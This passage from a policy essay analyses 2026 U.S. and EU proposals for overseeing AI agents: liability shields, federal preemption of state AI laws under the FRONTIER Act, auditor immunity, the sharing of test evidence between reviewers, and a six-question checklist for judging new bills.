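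The statutes explain most of the difference, because Congress had expressly overridden state requirements for devices but not for prescription drugs. The depth of the review also mattered. The court noted in *Riegel* that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full device application. In a 1996 case, it had refused to protect the maker of a device that reached the market by a shorter route, which took the FDA about 20 hours. By that measure, an agent's provider that has only filled in a registration form or completed a self-assessment has no good claim to protection.

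The best argument for protection from liability is that lawsuits can force good products off the market. A jury sees the person who was hurt and not the people who benefited. Henry and colleagues cite evidence that product liability drove Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, off the American market in 1983. Thirty years later, the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again. The threat of lawsuits may also discourage firms from running tests whose results a claimant could use against them.

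However, a review goes out of date. Opponents of protecting drug makers from lawsuits argued that the fear of being sued makes companies disclose new dangers and withdraw harmful drugs sooner. This argument is stronger for agents, which change far more often than drugs do. Protection from lawsuits can also turn a minimum standard into a maximum. In the earlier example, the wealthy firm that could cause $50 million of harm could satisfy the light rule with a $10,000 precaution, but the fear of lawsuits made it buy the $100,000 version. If passing the light review barred all claims, the firm would spend only $10,000, and society's net gain from the precaution would fall from $300,000 to $190,000.

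Henry and colleagues' economic case for shielding firms from liability applies only to products with large benefits to others, such as the Covid-19 vaccines, whose makers governments protected from lawsuits. Liability for harm leaves a firm with less money than an order to withdraw the product at the same point would, so the firm has less reason to pay for tests. But the authority in the model can still order a withdrawal, so the model does not support a bill that removes liability without creating that power. The three example agents probably do not qualify for a shield anyway.

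Current law and bills vary widely on this point:

- Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, courts presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage. A firm that passed its assessment gets no matching presumption in its favour.
- The AI AGENT Act would give certified agents a presumption of compliance, which the FTC could rebut.
- Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from some claims over errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools, on condition that the developers publish the models' specifications. The condition is disclosure, so a developer could earn the protection without anyone checking that the tool works.
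- The immunity clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers auditors. The Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations" to assess the largest developers. After a catastrophe, victims could sue an organisation that had assessed the model only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A business that lost $1 billion of property could not sue it at all.

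The auditors' immunity makes sense, because no auditing firm could insure itself against a catastrophe. With that immunity, auditors would have to be careful mainly to keep their licence. Under the bill, the department would have to revoke an auditor's licence if the expected benefits of a model it had verified did not outweigh the model's catastrophic risk, unless the auditor had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. Two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh that risk, so the department may find it hard to prove that one of them was wrong.

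### When a federal bill removes state rules

A federal bill can also take checks away. Several drafts from 2026 would override, or "preempt", state AI laws. A weak federal review before release could then displace a stronger state rule that works later. Suppose a federal test catches 30% of dangerous faults and a state's reporting rule catches 60% of the faults that reach it. Together they catch 72%. If the federal law removes the state rule, the share falls to 30%, below the 60% that the state rule would catch with no federal law.

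Supporters of preemption want a single set of rules because a developer sells the same model in every state, and filing fifty different incident forms would not make anyone safer. In a release from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters praised the FRONTIER Act for setting uniform standards in place of fifty state ones.

The bill's sponsors first proposed a broader override. Their June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but let them regulate use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, objected that it would turn the current floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling". LawAI, a legal research group, thought Congress should not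 pass the draft as it stood, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

The July bill is closer to that. It overrides state duties on developers in only three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers handle that risk, and incident reporting. States keep their general laws, their protections for children, and their rules on business use of AI and state purchasing. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the narrower preemption and the audit provisions in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. New York City's hiring audits and ordinary negligence claims would probably survive, so the override would change little for the three example agents.

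The bill's override could still remove useful warnings from developers. The bill's duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the override protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. A state therefore could not require a smaller developer to report that it had lost control of a model, and the federal law would not require it either. A court might read the override more narrowly because its headings refer to "frontier AI". The drafters could settle the matter by limiting the override to the developers that the bill regulates.

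The dates do not match either, because developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks and arrange their first audits, but the preemption section sets no later start date for the override and no expiry date. California might have to stop enforcing its own disclosure rules months before the federal ones began. The override may not even reach those rules, because it bars "new substantive obligations" and California's already exist. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the clause is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A better clause would end a state duty only once a federal duty on the same firm and subject had taken effect.

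In exchange, the country would get licensed auditors and other checks that those state laws lack. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect on delivery and last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. State attorneys general could request the audit reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day. States could probably still require developers to isolate dangerous tests, since that is not one of the three areas. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add such a rule to the bill after the Hugging Face break-in. If Congress adds it, states will need to check whether the override expands too.

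The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to the section on those orders. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act as well without such a reference, Homeland Security could lose part of the shutdown power that act would give it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill, H.R. 9925, has been in committee since 23 July. This bill too will lapse in January.

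It is harder to judge what states would get in return under the Senate's plans. The bill that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating would override state AI laws, according to Stan, but they had published no text by mid-September. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected the talks to be difficult.

Senator Blackburn's draft would replace state rules with a national standard. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* reports that it includes both the Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme, which has no pass mark, and the AI LEAD Act's product liability. The review would still be weak, but stronger liability would accompany it, which is better than a weak review alone. The draft also requires outside audits of "high-risk" systems for political bias. If the recruitment agent counted as high-risk, it would have to undergo an outside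 audit, which it now lacks, but the auditor would not have to check for bias against women.

### Sharing evidence between checks

A firm that faces several checks can often use the same evidence for more than one.

| Evidence | Usually made for | Can also serve | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of the agent's permissions | Assessment before release | Insurers, auditors, inspectors | What the agent does within its permissions |
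| Rankings of paired test CVs | Assessment before release | Tests of updates, checks for drift, discrimination claims | The effect of criteria an employer adds later |
| Action log with an outside fingerprint | Monitoring | Audits, incident reports, lawsuits | Anything the log has no field for |
| Developer's tests of the model | Model release | The provider's choice of safeguards | How the finished agent behaves |
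| Management-system certificate | Customers | Finding out who is responsible for what | Whether any agent works |

Under the FRONTIER Act, according to Trahan's summary, the largest developers would need both a yearly compliance audit and continuing assessment by a licensed organisation. Both involve checking whether the developer follows its own safety framework, so the same interviews and records could be used for that part of each.

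But when reviewers share evidence, a flaw in it affects all of their reviews. Suppose four reviewers want to test the recruitment agent. A good set of test CVs costs $50,000 to build and $2,000 to run, and any one set reveals half of the agent's faults.

| Arrangement | Total cost | Faults that all four miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer builds a set | $208,000 | 6% |
| All four use one set | $58,000 | 50% |
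| Three share a set and one builds another | $108,000 | 25% |

The first and third rows optimistically assume that separately built test sets miss different faults. Under any of these arrangements, the agent could carry four seals of approval, and a buyer who assumed that the reviewers had worked separately would greatly overestimate how much assurance the seals provide. Reviewers may also take less care when they know that three others are reviewing the same agent. A sensible rule would let reviewers share facts, such as logs and lists of permissions, but require at least one of them to choose its own test cases.

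Firms have a reason not to share frank incident reports, because claimants can use them in lawsuits. Under American patient safety law, hospitals can report errors to specialist organisations without creating evidence for a lawsuit, but courts can still obtain the patient's original records. Legislators could adopt the same compromise for agents by protecting a firm's analysis of an incident but not the logs.

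### Judging a new proposal

Anyone judging a new bill or standard can ask six questions about it. It helps to answer them for one particular agent and to note how much harm that agent could do before the check begins.

1. **Object.** Does someone examine the model, the finished agent, the firm's procedures or a single action? For agents, tests of the model alone are not enough.
2. **Trigger.** Which event starts the check, and can the worst harm happen first? Look for what happens when the agent changes, and for harm during testing.
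3. **Reviewer.** Who looks, who pays them and who can end their access? If the firm reviews itself, find out whether an outsider ever has to read the result.
4. **Evidence.** What must the firm hand over, who could have altered it, and what result counts as a failure? If a number of tests is missing, work out how many serious errors a day a passing agent could still make.
5. **Power.** What can the reviewer do about a bad result, and how quickly? New York City's hiring audits fall short here, because an employer can go on using a tool that did badly. Look also for a way to appeal against a wrongful order.
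6. **Remedy.** Who repairs the damage or pays for it, and do they have the money? Then list every lawsuit and state rule that the proposal would remove, and compare the date on which each one ends with the date on which its replacement begins.
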